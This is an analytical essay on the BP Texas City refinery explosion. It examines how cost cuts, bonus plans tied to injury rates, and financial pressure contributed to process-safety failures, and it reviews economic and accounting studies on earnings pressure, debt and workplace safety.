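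BP could not defend its staffing and training cuts at Texas City by pointing to automation, because the refinery had economised on that too. By July 2004, when its managers chose "people dependant" controls over new hardware, they had already halved the number of board operators in this part of the plant and cut the training budget. Either more automation or a larger, better-trained crew could have made the startup safer.

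## How performance measures and bonuses hide the growing risk

When BP halved its training budget at Texas City, the accounts showed the saving, but nothing showed how much more likely an explosion had become. Executives could have learned very little about that risk from the refinery's record of major accidents.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a well-kept refinery has a 1 in 500 chance of a major accident each year, and cost cuts raise it to 1 in 250. The probability of ten years without an accident is 98.0 per cent at the lower risk (0.998 to the power of 10) and 96.1 per cent at the higher. An executive who initially thinks the two risks equally likely should be only 50.5 per cent confident in the lower one after ten clean years. He would need about 550 clean years to become 75 per cent confident. If an explosion followed the first ten clean years, he should still be only about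 two-thirds sure that the risk was the higher one.

Smaller failures are common enough to be informative. Accidental releases at Texas City, for example, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If releases happened independently and at a steady rate, two yearly totals of that size would seldom differ by more than about 60. Chance therefore can't explain a rise of 208, although better reporting may explain some of it. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager warned his colleagues that process safety was easy to ignore because serious incidents were infrequent. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, he also had a figure showing that Texas City had lost $136 million through process safety failures so far that year, over 90 per cent of the total for all BP's refineries.

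A count of releases is a lagging indicator because it counts failures that have already happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of inspections completed on time, measures whether people are keeping up the safeguards. It can reveal a problem before anything leaks, but only in the safeguards it covers. Staff at Texas City could have tested every instrument on the critical list and still missed the tower's level transmitter, which was not on the list.

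### What injury rates measure

BP's managers mostly judged safety by injuries. In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the head of refining and marketing, four months after the furnace fire and two months after a contractor had died in a fall inside a tower. The rate excluded deaths, so when hot water and steam burned three workers that September, killing two, it would have included at most the survivor.

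BP's safety programmes had the same emphasis. In 2001 the refinery's managers blamed unsafe acts for 90 per cent of injuries, and in 2004, under an expanded behaviour programme, staff filed 48,000 observations of people at work. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the programme did not usually cover safety systems or what managers did.

The industry kept citing injury rates after the Texas City explosion. Johnson (2010), in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, quotes an adviser at the American Petroleum Institute who said the data supported the industry's "improved safety record". Refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2008, against 5 in manufacturing as a whole. This is good evidence that refineries protect people from everyday injuries, but Bill Hoyle, a former manager of investigations at the CSB, replied that Texas City had also had a very low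 rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles". A trade association gave Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its gold award for safety in 2006 and 2007. In April 2010, a fire there killed seven workers. The refinery may have changed in between, but a federal official complained that the association based its awards only on the absence of slips, trips and falls.

### What BP's executives knew

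BP's policy required the leader of each refinery to report on safety every year to the group chief executive. In practice, the staff of the vice president for refining combined the refineries' reports into one, which the refining and marketing division used to compile its own report for the chief executive. The division's 2004 report on risks claimed "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

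The chief executive and the board may have known little, but the refining executives who set the budget knew about the deaths and had been warned. In October 2004 the refinery's leader gave them a presentation that included pictures of the dead. In February 2005 his managers told two vice presidents about the budget cuts, the condition of the equipment and the backlog of safety actions.

They also had a measure that seemed to show the refinery was getting safer. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that the executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of measure affected a decision, but the explanation was given after the accident, and BP's managers had reason to prefer it to a financial one.

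### What BP paid for

Texas City's staff received a bonus under BP's Variable Pay Plan, and refining executives in London approved the payments. Senior managers also had their performance contracts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes what counted under each:

| Measure | Managers' performance contracts | Site bonus, 2003–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and financial results | Largest share | 50% for "cost leadership" |
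| Safety | Usually under 20%, including health and environment | 10% |
| Recordable injury rate | Counted | The only safety measure |
| Deaths | Counted | Not counted |
| Process safety indicators | Not counted | Not counted |

The refinery did have process safety indicators. A small group of specialists tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of process safety actions, which are the improvements that audits and investigations call for.

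Completion of these actions counted towards the bonus until 2003. The completion rate was 95 per cent in 2002 and 79 per cent in 2004, against a target of 90 per cent. The process safety manager said it had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula. He was well placed to judge, but tight budgets and vacant posts could also have lowered the rate. The 95 per cent figure may also have overstated the work done, because staff who earn a bonus for closing actions have a reason to mark unfinished ones as complete. At the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33 per cent of the actions from its process safety investigations.

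On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader praised his supervisors for safety efforts that had prompted the vice president for refining to raise the site's bonus scores. Three people had died at the site in the previous year. The vice president evidently wanted to reward safety, but he rewarded the efforts he could see.

### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a bonus for one task can harm another. It considers workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Another example is a factory worker who is paid for each item produced and also has to look after the machine.

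In a simple version of the theory, a manager spends t₁ hours on cutting costs and t₂ hours on looking after safeguards. Bonuses pay w₁ and w₂ for an hour of each, and C is the personal cost of the total hours worked. The manager chooses the hours that make this as large as possible:

w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the manager will do both only if w₁, the extra pay for controlling costs, equals w₂, the extra pay for looking after the safeguards. If the company cannot measure how well the safeguards are looked after, it cannot pay for that work, so w₂ is zero. The manager will then look after the safeguards only if w₁ is also zero. A company that needs both tasks done should therefore pay a fixed salary, even if it can measure costs perfectly.

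This conclusion depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. Suppose a manager on a fixed salary will work 50 hours a week and divide them as the company asks. Each hour spent cutting costs saves $1,000. Each of the first 15 hours spent on safeguards reduces expected accident losses by $3,000, and further hours achieve nothing. The company asks for 35 hours on costs and 15 on safeguards, work worth $80,000 a week. It then introduces a bonus for cost savings, and the manager works 55 hours, all of them on costs. Reported savings rise from $35,000 to $55,000 a week, but the total value of the manager's work falls by $25,000.

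Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the theory to employees who look after a company asset. If nobody can measure how the asset's value is changing, the company should offer at most weak incentives for current output. They found some support in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström presented multitasking as part of a shift in his work away from models narrowly focused on pay for performance.

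A refinery manager is also an employee in charge of an asset that is hard to value, so on this theory BP should not have based half of a bonus on cost. But the theory's most extreme prediction, that the manager will neglect safeguards completely, assumes a manager who cares only about pay and effort. Texas City's leader fought to restore part of the 2005 budget, which such a manager would not have done. BP also imposed many of the cuts through budgets, which would have reduced maintenance even if everybody had earned a fixed salary. One mechanic has little effect on a whole refinery's costs, so the site bonus gave each worker only a weak financial reason to neglect anything.

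Another remedy in the theory is to give the hard-to-measure task to someone else, who is paid a fixed wage. Texas City seemed to have done something like this, since its process safety group had a manager and four coordinators. But the group also oversaw the safety reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year, and it could not repair a transmitter itself. The people who controlled the mechanics and the money still had cost targets. Separating the jobs would have helped more if the group had also had a budget or the power to stop a startup.

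### Whether paying for safety works

Managers in hazardous industries often dislike the idea that money might influence their safety decisions. In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins used interviews, observation and company documents to study senior managers at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They concluded that bonuses do affect priorities, partly because people want approval and recognition for their contribution. That would explain how a bonus plan could influence a whole refinery even if each worker had little money at stake, since everyone can see what head office values when a plan gives half its weight to cost and a tenth to injuries.

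Maslen and Hopkins therefore argue that a company that rewards financial results must also reward the prevention of major accidents. If prevention is hard to measure, multitask theory suggests weakening the financial bonus instead. Maslen and Hopkins's study supports the claim that bonuses influence managers, but it did not test whether companies that changed their bonuses had fewer accidents. Their book, *Risky Rewards*, also considers how such payments can have perverse consequences.

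The most obvious danger is that people will stop reporting problems. E&MJ's *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information* describes five mines, four of which offered all their miners money or other rewards if nobody reported an injury during a set period, such as a month. If one miner reported an injury, all of them would lose the reward. In *Beware Sunny Days*, a company lawyer's commentary on the Texas City explosion, Caron (2021) warns that pressure to reduce audit findings can make audits less strict, so that fewer problems are reported.

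After the furnace fire at Texas City in March 2004, BP's investigators had already concluded that the workplace's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". A year later, the refinery's safety plan listed as a key risk that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". If BP had simply added releases to the bonus formula, staff might have reported fewer releases without preventing any more of them.

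Rewarding people for reporting more hazards doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Cognitive heterogeneity and incentive design in safety governance*, Chen, Gao and colleagues surveyed 219 people and conducted 75 interviews at a PetroChina oilfield unit. Workers there filed many hazard reports, yet major risks persisted, and one of the four types of employee the researchers identified was the "Reward-Seeker". Rewarding the number of reports can favour minor hazards, because a worker can file a dozen reports about missing handrails in the time it takes to diagnose one faulty relief valve.

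Misreporting is a bigger problem for bonuses that reward low counts of injuries or releases than for bonuses that reward tests and inspections, because an auditor can retest a sample of alarms but can't easily find an injury that nobody reported. Inspection records can still be false, though. Supervisors at Texas City signed off instrument checks that technicians had not finished, even though process safety indicators did not count towards the bonus. A company that pays for completed inspections therefore needs someone who doesn't share in the bonus to check them.

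### The Telos survey

A company that cannot rely on its indicators can ask its staff about safety. In late 2004 the leader of the Texas City refinery commissioned consultants from the Telos Group to find out the "brutal facts" about safety there. They surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors, and reported in January 2005.

The consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They concluded that pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing were the main causes of accidents at the site. They also concluded that the refinery recognised and rewarded production and meeting the budget before anything else. Employees thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. Many said the refinery lacked the resources for inspection, training and any staff beyond those needed for normal operation.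 Workers ranked "making money" first among management's priorities and "people" last, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*.

Because the survey came before the explosion, hindsight cannot have influenced the answers. The refinery's management had asked for it and accepted the findings, so BP could hardly dismiss it as hostile. But it recorded only opinions, and it took place soon after a fatal accident, when people were probably more worried than usual. Employees could say they feared a catastrophe, but the published findings do not show that anyone expected one in this tower. The survey is good evidence of the pressures people felt but weaker evidence of the size of the risk.

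The consultants' explanation was that personal safety, like budgets, "counted" for or against managers while they were in the job, but the consequences of saving on equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch". Managers at Texas City seldom stayed long. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. The consultants said that they had never seen leadership change so often, and that safety initiatives lasted no longer than the leaders who began them.

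Rapid turnover also means each new manager has to learn which equipment is in poor condition. But a newcomer may notice problems that everyone else has got used to, as the new director did in 2002. He was still at the refinery in March 2005, by then as its leader, so turnover cannot explain why so many of the problems his 2002 study found remained uncorrected.

### Drift towards the boundary

Safety can also decline without badly designed bonuses or managers who expect to leave. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails economically, the workload is more than people will accept, or people lose control of the hazard. Managers avoid the first by demanding efficiency, and workers avoid the second by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both responses tend to bring work closer to an accident. People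 constantly vary how they work and keep the variations that save money or effort.

People who weaken one layer of protection may not notice the danger, because nothing visible happens while the other layers hold. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on what people in other departments have done to those layers. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium to decisions by people who worked separately on matters such as cargo, passenger numbers and timetables. Each was trying to do a normal job efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined. He thought that if one final error had not caused such an accident, another probably would have later.

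Rasmussen's account adds to the multitask argument because it does not require anyone to knowingly trade safety for a bonus. At Texas City, one group placed trailers near the unit, another postponed the transmitter repair, and a third left a single board operator to run the startup. The account may also explain why safety campaigns disappoint. Rasmussen argued that a campaign counters the pressure for efficiency only while it lasts, and that people may use up any extra safety margin engineers provide. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

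*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that the account is consistent, but not that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built the pressures into it. Almost any accident can also be described as the result of drift once it has happened. Nor does the account fit everything at Texas City, where the open blowdown stack was a hazard that two companies had kept rather than a safeguard that had gradually weakened.

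The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can approach the boundary without feeling they are taking a risk. She studied NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles had returned safely. Engineers and managers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, they were mostly following NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, rather than knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule.

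The startups at Texas City fit this description well. Crews routinely filled the tower above the transmitter's range, and in nearly half of the startups over five years the level stayed out of range for more than an hour. They did it to protect the furnace, not to earn a bonus, so removing cost from the bonus plan would probably not have changed the practice. The refinery's computers recorded these levels, but operators did not report them as deviations and managers did not review them. BP also had a computer program to alert managers when a unit went outside its safe limits, but it was not fully working and did not pick up high levels in this unit's towers.

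## What statistical studies find about financial pressure and safety

To learn how often financial pressure makes workplaces more dangerous, economists and accounting researchers have compared thousands of workplaces. The history of one refinery isn't enough to establish this, because many companies cut costs in 1999 and very few of their plants exploded. The studies mostly use the injury logs that US employers must keep. These logs mainly measure personal safety, so they provide limited evidence about explosions.

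### Companies that just meet the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched workplace injury records that OSHA collected between 2002 and 2011 with the earnings of the companies that owned the workplaces. The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 establishment-years (one workplace for one year), according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher when a company met the consensus earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. At the median workplace of such a company, about one employee in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with one in 27 at other companies.

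Managers have a strong reason to avoid missing an earnings forecast, even slightly. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel give the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22 per cent when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. Other news in an earnings report can also move the share price, but few managers would want to risk such a fall.

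Outsiders can't see a manager cancel a training course to meet an earnings forecast, so the researchers had to infer such decisions from how companies' earnings compared with the forecast. A company heading for a small miss can cut spending or raise output until it meets or slightly beats the forecast. A company heading for a large miss usually can't close the gap, and one comfortably ahead doesn't need to. The group at or just above the forecast should therefore contain an unusually large share of companies that strained to get there.

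The group just above the forecast must also contain companies that reached it without putting extra pressure on their workplaces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 in every 100 had applied such pressure, and that it raises injuries by 40 per cent. The group's average would then be 12 per cent higher (0.3 × 40), about the difference Caskey and Ozel found. The average would be the same if all 100 had applied milder pressure that raised injuries by 12 per cent at each company, so the comparison cannot show whether a few companies have a serious problem or many have a mild one.

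Two further results make a coincidence less likely. Among companies just above the forecast, a 10 per cent rise in output per employee went with about 1 per cent more injuries, relative to other companies. Injuries were also higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending by an abnormal amount. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used a broad category of overheads as a crude measure. It could miss cuts like those at Texas City, because a refinery would normally count much of its maintenance as a cost of production. The link between output per employee and injuries need not involve neglected equipment, since people who hurry or work long hours can get hurt in a well-kept plant.

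The difference was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries do more to raise a company's insurance premiums, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. This suggests that companies take more care when injuries are expensive. But employers keep the injury logs themselves, and those with more to lose from a recorded injury also have more reason not to record it.

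Caskey and Ozel have described managers' behavior in two ways, and the injury data fit both. In their summary, they wrote that managers and workers lose sight of safety while chasing a target. Ozel told Magelssen (2017), in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, that managers "might decide to risk injuries" in the interest of investors. A reminder might help a manager who has lost sight of safety, but it would do little for one who has weighed the risk of injuries and accepted it.

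The study also does not prove that the forecast caused the injuries. A surge in orders could both tire workers and lift a company just over its forecast. Companies that narrowly missed their forecasts presumably felt much the same pressure, so the study may actually be comparing companies that found something to cut with companies that did not. Because the injury records are annual totals, nobody can check whether injuries rose in the weeks before a company closed its books.

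### Analysts as monitors

Analysts' forecasts can put pressure on managers, but analysts also monitor how managers run the company. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) examines which effect is stronger. It uses the same OSHA records, covering 31,336 establishment-years at 1,856 companies, and counts how many analysts followed each company.

Companies with more analysts had lower injury rates. The rate at a company with many analysts (the 75th percentile) was an estimated 1.27 injuries per 100 workers lower than at one with few (the 25th percentile), a difference equal to 16.4 per cent of the average rate. That estimate does not allow for lasting differences between industries or workplaces, but other versions of the analysis did. All versions linked more analysts to fewer injuries, though the smallest estimate was less than a quarter of the largest.

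Well-run companies may attract more analysts. To get round this, Bradley and colleagues studied eight closures and eight mergers of brokerage firms. When a brokerage shuts, its analysts stop following companies for reasons unrelated to those companies' factories. The researchers compared workplaces whose owners lost an analyst this way with similar workplaces whose owners did not, from three years before the event to three years after. Injury rates in the first group rose by 33 per cent relative to the second.

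This is better evidence of causation than the simple comparison, but the estimated effect is so large that it is hard to believe. A closure or merger would usually leave a company with only one fewer analyst, yet the estimated effect is twice that of moving from few analysts to many. The true effect is probably much smaller.

Both findings can be right. When Bradley and colleagues added an indicator for companies that had narrowly met their forecast, those companies still had more injuries, and companies with more analysts still had fewer. Analyst coverage is a long-term condition, whereas narrowly meeting a forecast happens in a particular year. Suppose a company with few analysts ordinarily has 8 injuries per 100 workers a year, one with many has 7, and narrowly meeting the forecast raises either rate by 12 per cent. The rates would rise to about 9.0 and 7.8, so the company with many analysts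 would have more injuries than usual but still fewer than the other company has in an ordinary year.

The effect of head-office supervision on safety also seems to depend on financial pressure. Workplaces that are easy to reach from headquarters normally commit fewer violations, but according to UCLA Anderson Review, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that this reverses when managers are under pressure to meet earnings expectations.

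There is less reason to expect analysts to improve process safety, because they can easily monitor injury rates but have no comparable figure for the condition of relief valves. Bradley and colleagues quote a Morgan Stanley analyst who praised a manufacturer for cutting its injury rate from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees. Their other example is an analyst's report that discussed an explosion that had killed six people at a drug-packaging plant seven years earlier. In Stein's model, managers cut the spending that investors cannot observe, so more analysts might protect workers from falls without changing the pressure on maintenance.

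### Debt and shortages of cash

A company can meet its forecast and still be short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied such shortages using 43,721 establishment-years from 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Their injury records came from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey.

The study compared each workplace with itself in other years, so permanent differences between workplaces, such as a foundry and an office, don't affect the results. When a company's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6 per cent higher. Injuries that kept somebody off work rose by 6.5 per cent, and in industries with a lot of physical equipment, total injuries rose by 7.7 per cent. The average workplace had 353 employees and roughly 15 injuries a year, so the 5.6 per cent increase amounts to less than one extra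 injury a year. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it unlikely that the cost of injuries was driving companies to borrow.

Other results in the same analysis gave the theory less support. Workplaces whose owners had more cash and higher cash flow had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They concluded that these results were not strong evidence of a causal link.

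Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unconnected with safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent, and they brought home $312 billion. In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce, which hurt companies that happened to have debt falling due. During the 2000s the oil price rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel and then fell, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries broadly fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. An increase in cash flow of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, would lower injuries by about 8 to 12 per cent.

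Three unrelated events are more persuasive than one, since a hidden cause would have to bias all three results in the same direction. The oil comparison is the closest to BP's situation but also the weakest, because it rests on 150 workplaces at 19 companies. It assumes that the oil price affects those workplaces only by changing how much cash their owner has. That is reasonable for an oil company's plastics factory but not for its refinery, which buys crude oil.

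By contrast, Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each workplace with itself over time, and that a company may cut safety spending in ways an inspector would not penalise. These criticisms are fair, but the finding could still be right. Jensen argued that debt forces managers to run companies efficiently, and an efficient factory may well be safer.

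Lenders can also add pressure. If a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain a say in how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, finds that safety for ordinary employees gets worse after such a breach, and attributes this to the cost cutting that creditors impose. This fits what private companies told Graham and colleagues about their loans.

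Studies of airlines come closer to process safety because they count serious accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Rose (1990) and Dionne and colleagues (1997) both found more such accidents at airlines with lower operating margins. Dionne and colleagues also found some sign that debt mattered, but only for airlines that owed more than they owned. This fits Shavell's argument, since a company with nothing left to lose has little reason to fear a larger bill. However, these studies cover a small number of companies in one industry, and a passenger airline may lose customers after a crash in a way a refinery does not after an explosion.

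### When private equity buys a company

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it some years later. Such owners have a reputation for cutting costs. According to Texas McCombs' *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, Cohn and his co-authors found that injuries fell after buyouts, though they had expected them to rise.

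Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed 395 workplaces of 114 listed companies that private-equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before the buyout to the four years after, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 per cent relative to the matched workplaces. The fall began in the second year, about when one would expect new working practices to show results.

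Surprise inspections by OSHA, which companies do not control, suggest that the fall in reported injuries after buyouts was not simply due to new owners discouraging reports. After a buyout, inspectors became about 9 to 12 per cent less likely to find a violation, and 22 to 29 per cent less likely to find a serious one. The companies also cut staff, but mostly at workplaces with few injuries, so the loss of dangerous jobs does not explain the fall.

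Injuries may have fallen because the companies no longer faced pressure from the stock market. They fell more at companies that had previously had many analysts, shareholders who traded often, or accounts that suggested earnings management. One former private-equity executive told the researchers that his firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall in the first two years, which he said listed companies cannot do. The finding about analysts is hard to reconcile with that of Bradley and colleagues, who found that losing analysts made workplaces more dangerous. Large companies have more analysts, so the finding about injuries falling more at companies with many analysts may reflect company size instead.

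In a 2018 draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw linked the fall in injuries after buyouts to relief from short-term market pressure, but in the 2020 version they call conclusions about investment horizons speculative. Executives also described closer monitoring and more detailed measurement of operations after a buyout, which could reduce injuries even without any change in market pressure. Buyers may also prefer badly run companies that they know how to improve.

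Four years is also a short time to judge maintenance, because the effects of cutting preventive work can take a while to appear. An owner who plans to sell could improve everyday safety, which a buyer can check, and leave repairs to the next owner. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but injury rates would not reveal it if it had.

### Forecasts, cash and ownership

People who blame "profit pressure" for accidents often mean different things: a forecast the company is about to miss, a lack of cash, or ownership by private investors. The studies measure these separately, and one adds another cause, the profit a site loses when it stops producing. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines as world prices rose and fell.

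| Event | Forecast pressure | Money available | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company just meets its forecast (Caskey and Ozel) | High | May be plentiful | 5–15% higher |
| Debt rises by 22% of assets (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Not isolated | Less | 5.6% higher |
| Private equity buys a listed company (Cohn and colleagues) | Ends | Usually more debt | 11–15% lower |
| Private equity buys a private company (Cohn and colleagues) | None before or after | Usually more debt | No clear change |
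| Metal price rises (Charles and colleagues) | Not studied | More | Higher |
| Mine gains cash flow only (Charles and colleagues) | Not studied | More | Lower |

Cash is the financial factor most consistently linked to injuries. Companies with less cash had more injuries in the debt comparison and broadly in all three events that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, and mines that gained cash and nothing else had fewer. Injuries fell after buyouts, even though buyouts add debt. But they fell less after the buyouts that added the most debt, which suggests that borrowing did some harm and that something else outweighed it.

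The evidence is weakest for an effect of private ownership itself. Private-equity firms take control in buyouts of both listed and private companies, but injuries clearly fell only after buyouts of listed ones. The private sample had just 108 workplaces, so it could have been too small to reveal a moderate change, although a direct comparison of the two groups also found a difference. Neither group provides much evidence about firms that stay in family hands, or about state-owned companies sold to investors. Gilje and Wittry, who study ownership and workplace safety, describe the existing evidence as limited.

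The mining study found that injuries and breaches of safety rules both increased substantially when metal prices rose, even though the mines were earning more. A profitable site can be dangerous because each hour spent on an inspection costs more in lost sales when the price is high. If stopping a mine loses $10,000 an hour at ordinary prices and $20,000 in a boom, a ten-hour repair costs $100,000 more during the boom.

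A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for the cuts planned at Texas City in late 2004, because the refinery had just made more than $1 billion. High margins would have made each day of a turnaround more expensive, and the refinery had restarted units with known defects when time ran short. Lack of cash better explains the cuts in 1999, when oil had recently been at about $10 a barrel. Even in 2004, though, a division with a fixed capital budget could have been short of money while the company had plenty, and a study of the parent company's finances would not detect this.

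The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Caskey and Ozel used the same OSHA records as Bradley and colleagues, and Caskey and Ozel's database has remained available to others. A flaw in how employers filled in their logs would affect every paper that uses these records. OSHA stopped collecting them after 2011, when the money ran out.

### What injury counts miss

Texas City reported its lowest ever injury rate in 2004, the year before the explosion. In any of these injury studies, it would have counted as a workplace that got safer under heavy financial pressure, and therefore as slight evidence against the theory.

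Across US workplaces, fires and explosions caused only 0.1 per cent of the injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day in 2014, according to government figures that Cohn and colleagues reproduce. If their number had doubled and nothing else had changed, total injuries would have risen by only 0.1 per cent. A finding that injuries rise by 12 per cent when a company just meets its forecast therefore provides almost no direct evidence about explosions.

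Counting explosions instead would not solve the problem, because they are too rare. Suppose a study had 35,000 plant-years, of which 5,000 belonged to companies just above the forecast, and a major accident normally happened once in 500 plant-years. The 5,000 plant-years would produce about 10 accidents. If financial pressure raised the risk by 12 per cent, they would produce about 11, and chance alone commonly moves that count by three in either direction. The increase would be twice the usual chance variation only if the group had about 140,000 plant-years, enough to produce about 280 accidents at the normal rate.

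Researchers could get further by counting leaks, which are much more common. The closest research so far is on pollution, and it uses the same test as Caskey and Ozel. A 2022 study, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that US companies released about 15 per cent more toxic chemicals when they met their forecast or beat it by up to two cents. It covered more than 4,500 plants, including chemical works and refineries, between 1994 and 2018. Companies that missed the forecast badly or beat it easily showed no such increase.

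The extra pollution went into the air rather than into water or the ground. Releases of ozone and lead, which regulators watch much more closely, did not rise. Companies therefore seem to have saved money where they were least likely to be caught, as Stein's model would predict. Evidence from China is more mixed. Smith School of Business' *Cooking the Books, Cooking the Planet* reports that manufacturers there emitted more sulphur dioxide when they just met forecasts, but only if the central government controlled them. Private Chinese companies facing forecasts did not pollute more, which is hard to explain if shareholder pressure alone drives the pollution.

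Pollution is closer to process safety than a sprained ankle is, because it depends on how a company runs and maintains its equipment. It still differs from an accident, because a plant can switch off a device that cleans its exhaust gases, save money that day, and switch it back on the next year. A neglected relief valve stays neglected and may do no harm for a decade.

The US pollution records list one-off releases separately from routine ones. These releases mostly come from accidents and other abnormal events, and they averaged about 100 pounds per plant a year, out of a total of roughly 120,000. The researchers used them only as a statistical control, to stop unusual events from distorting their comparison of pollution. Testing whether one-off releases rise when a company is about to miss its forecast would come much closer to the question that Texas City raises. However, companies report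 these figures themselves, and a plant that has cut its staff may be slower to notice a leak.

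## What accident investigations show, and where the explanation fails

Explosions are too rare for the statistical studies to count, so most of the evidence that financial pressure helps to cause them comes from investigations of individual accidents. An investigator with access to a company's files can trace a skipped repair back to a budget cut. At Texas City, investigators can do this for some of the failures but not for others.

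### From the budget to the tower

BP's executives asked for a 25 per cent cut in 1999, the refinery came close to making it, and BP's own analysts later linked the poor state of the equipment to lower maintenance spending. It is harder to connect those cuts to the failures of 23 March 2005. The table sorts the main failures by how well the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's evidence supports a connection.

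| Failure | Connection with money | Evidence for the connection |
|---|---|---|
| No flare on the blowdown drum | Manager chose to save $150,000 on a shared pipe | Documented |
| One board operator for three units | BP merged two posts after the 1999 cost target | Documented, but the benefit of a second operator is inferred |
| Operators not trained for an overfilled tower | BP halved the training budget | Documented, but the benefit of more training is inferred |
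| No study of the unit's relief valves | Budget cuts delayed it | Documented for only the last part of the delay |
| Level transmitter not repaired | Too little time left in the shutdown | Lack of time documented, financial reason inferred |
| Trailers close to the unit | The site was convenient | Weak |
| Poor shift handover | None found | None |

The link to the missing flare is the firmest, because the refinery's manager gave his reason in an email three years before the accident.

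Budget cuts prolonged the delay to the relief-valve study, but the link is weaker here because an engineer's mistake had helped to hide the problem for eight years. In March 1994, when the study was already overdue, the engineer read a contractor's review of the pipes that emptied into the blowdown drum and concluded that it covered all of them. It left out the pipe from this tower. The refinery used his conclusion to close a safety action on the relief valves, and the Clean Streams team didn't discover that no study existed until September 2002.

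Supervisors said that too little time remained in the shutdown to repair the level transmitter, but the reason for the hurry is not established. A longer shutdown would normally reduce a refinery's production. On the morning of 23 March, however, the refinery may have had little to gain from starting the unit, since managers believed the tanks for its product were full. No manager above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged authorising the startup. Pressure from head office is therefore a poor explanation for starting that day, though it could still explain why the shutdown was too short for the repairs.

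Longer-term neglect of the instruments is easier to show. Technicians described the unit's instruments as run-down, and investigators found no record of any work on the level transmitter in the previous five years. Texas City's maintenance records were poor, though, so some work may have gone unrecorded.

### The handover and the trailers

The operator who had filled the tower overnight left about an hour before his shift ended. The day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. In between, the day board operator took over from a colleague who had been running the other two units and knew little about the filling. If everyone had kept to their scheduled hours, the two crews could have talked at no extra cost to BP.

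BP also had no policy at Texas City on what one shift should tell the next. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had studied the problem, changed its practice, and presented the results at an engineering conference in 1995. Texas City could have adopted the same practice at almost no cost.

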